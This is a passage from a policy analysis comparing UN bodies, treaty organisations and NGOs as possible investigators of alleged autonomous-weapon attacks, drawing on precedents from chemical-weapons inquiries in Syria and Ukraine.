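| UN commission of inquiry | The Human Rights Council, by majority vote | The accused state, by refusing entry | By consent | Mostly lawyers and human rights investigators |
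| UN sanctions panel | The Security Council | Any permanent member, when the mandate needs renewal | The Council can order states to cooperate | Mostly arms and finance specialists |
| Non-governmental group | The group itself | Nobody, though it may run out of money | Whatever witnesses, armies or companies allow | Varies widely |

A General Assembly mandate would probably be the quickest to create. The broad support for the Assembly's recent resolution on autonomous weapons suggests there may be enough votes for one. But the UNSGM built on an existing ban, the Geneva Protocol, and no equivalent ban exists for AI.

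The Assembly could still ask for the facts, such as whether a person or software chose the convoy, but the accused state would have no duty to let anyone into its control station.

A treaty organisation would have the strongest right to enter a country, and its staff could practise on drone software before the first accusation. But powerful states might not join. Wan and colleagues recommend the approach that produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions, in which states agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline and allowed voting, so no single state could block the text. They count 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China did not sign, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions openly. An AI inspectorate created this way might have the right to enter only countries that own no autonomous weapons. It could still examine wreckage on a member's territory,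 which would be useful if the attacker came from outside the treaty.

The Security Council can order any state to cooperate, whether or not it has joined a treaty. But its permanent members include several of the leading developers of military AI. They might agree to investigate an armed group, as they did with Islamic State, or a small state without a protector. They would be much less likely to agree if one of them, or a close ally, were accused.

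UN panels and commissions already handle such cases. The Panel of Experts on Libya reported on the Kargu-2, and a UN mission counted the dead at Minab. Human Rights Council commissions don't depend on the Security Council, but sanctions panels do, and Russia used its veto to end the panel on North Korea in 2024. The main weakness of these bodies is technical. The Libya panel, for example, had little evidence that the Kargu-2 had operated autonomously. Adding two or three forensic engineers to these teams would be cheap and would not require a new treaty.

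Non-governmental groups can start investigating the day after an alleged attack. Human Rights Watch had published its conclusions on Khan Sheikhoun by May 2017, five months before the JIM published its own. But working quickly can lead to mistakes, as Human Rights Watch's map of the Ghouta rockets showed. METR's work at OpenAI was technically stronger than anything a UN panel has done on AI, but it depended on the company's permission, and few armies would grant such permission.

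### When the accused is the powerful state

Syria had a powerful ally in Russia but was not itself a great power. When Russia used its veto in the Security Council, other states turned to bodies where it had no veto. The UN General Assembly created the IIIM, and the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties approved the mandate for the IIT. Russia disputed the legality of both mechanisms but could not stop them.

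States have done less when Russia itself is accused. Despite calls for the OPCW to name whoever used tear gas in Ukraine, its members have not created an equivalent of the IIT to do so. In November 2023 they declined to re-elect Russia to the Executive Council, though probably more because of the invasion than the tear gas. A great power can therefore lose influence in a treaty organisation and still keep investigators away from its own bases and command posts.

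The designers of an AI investigation could at least avoid one of the JIM's weaknesses. Its mandate ended unless the Council voted to renew it, so a single veto was enough to close it. If the mandate had been open-ended, Russia would have needed a new resolution to close the JIM, and the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed that. Russia might never have agreed to such a mandate in 2015. But the General Assembly or a treaty's members could create a permanent investigator without Russia's agreement, and opponents would then need enough votes to abolish it.
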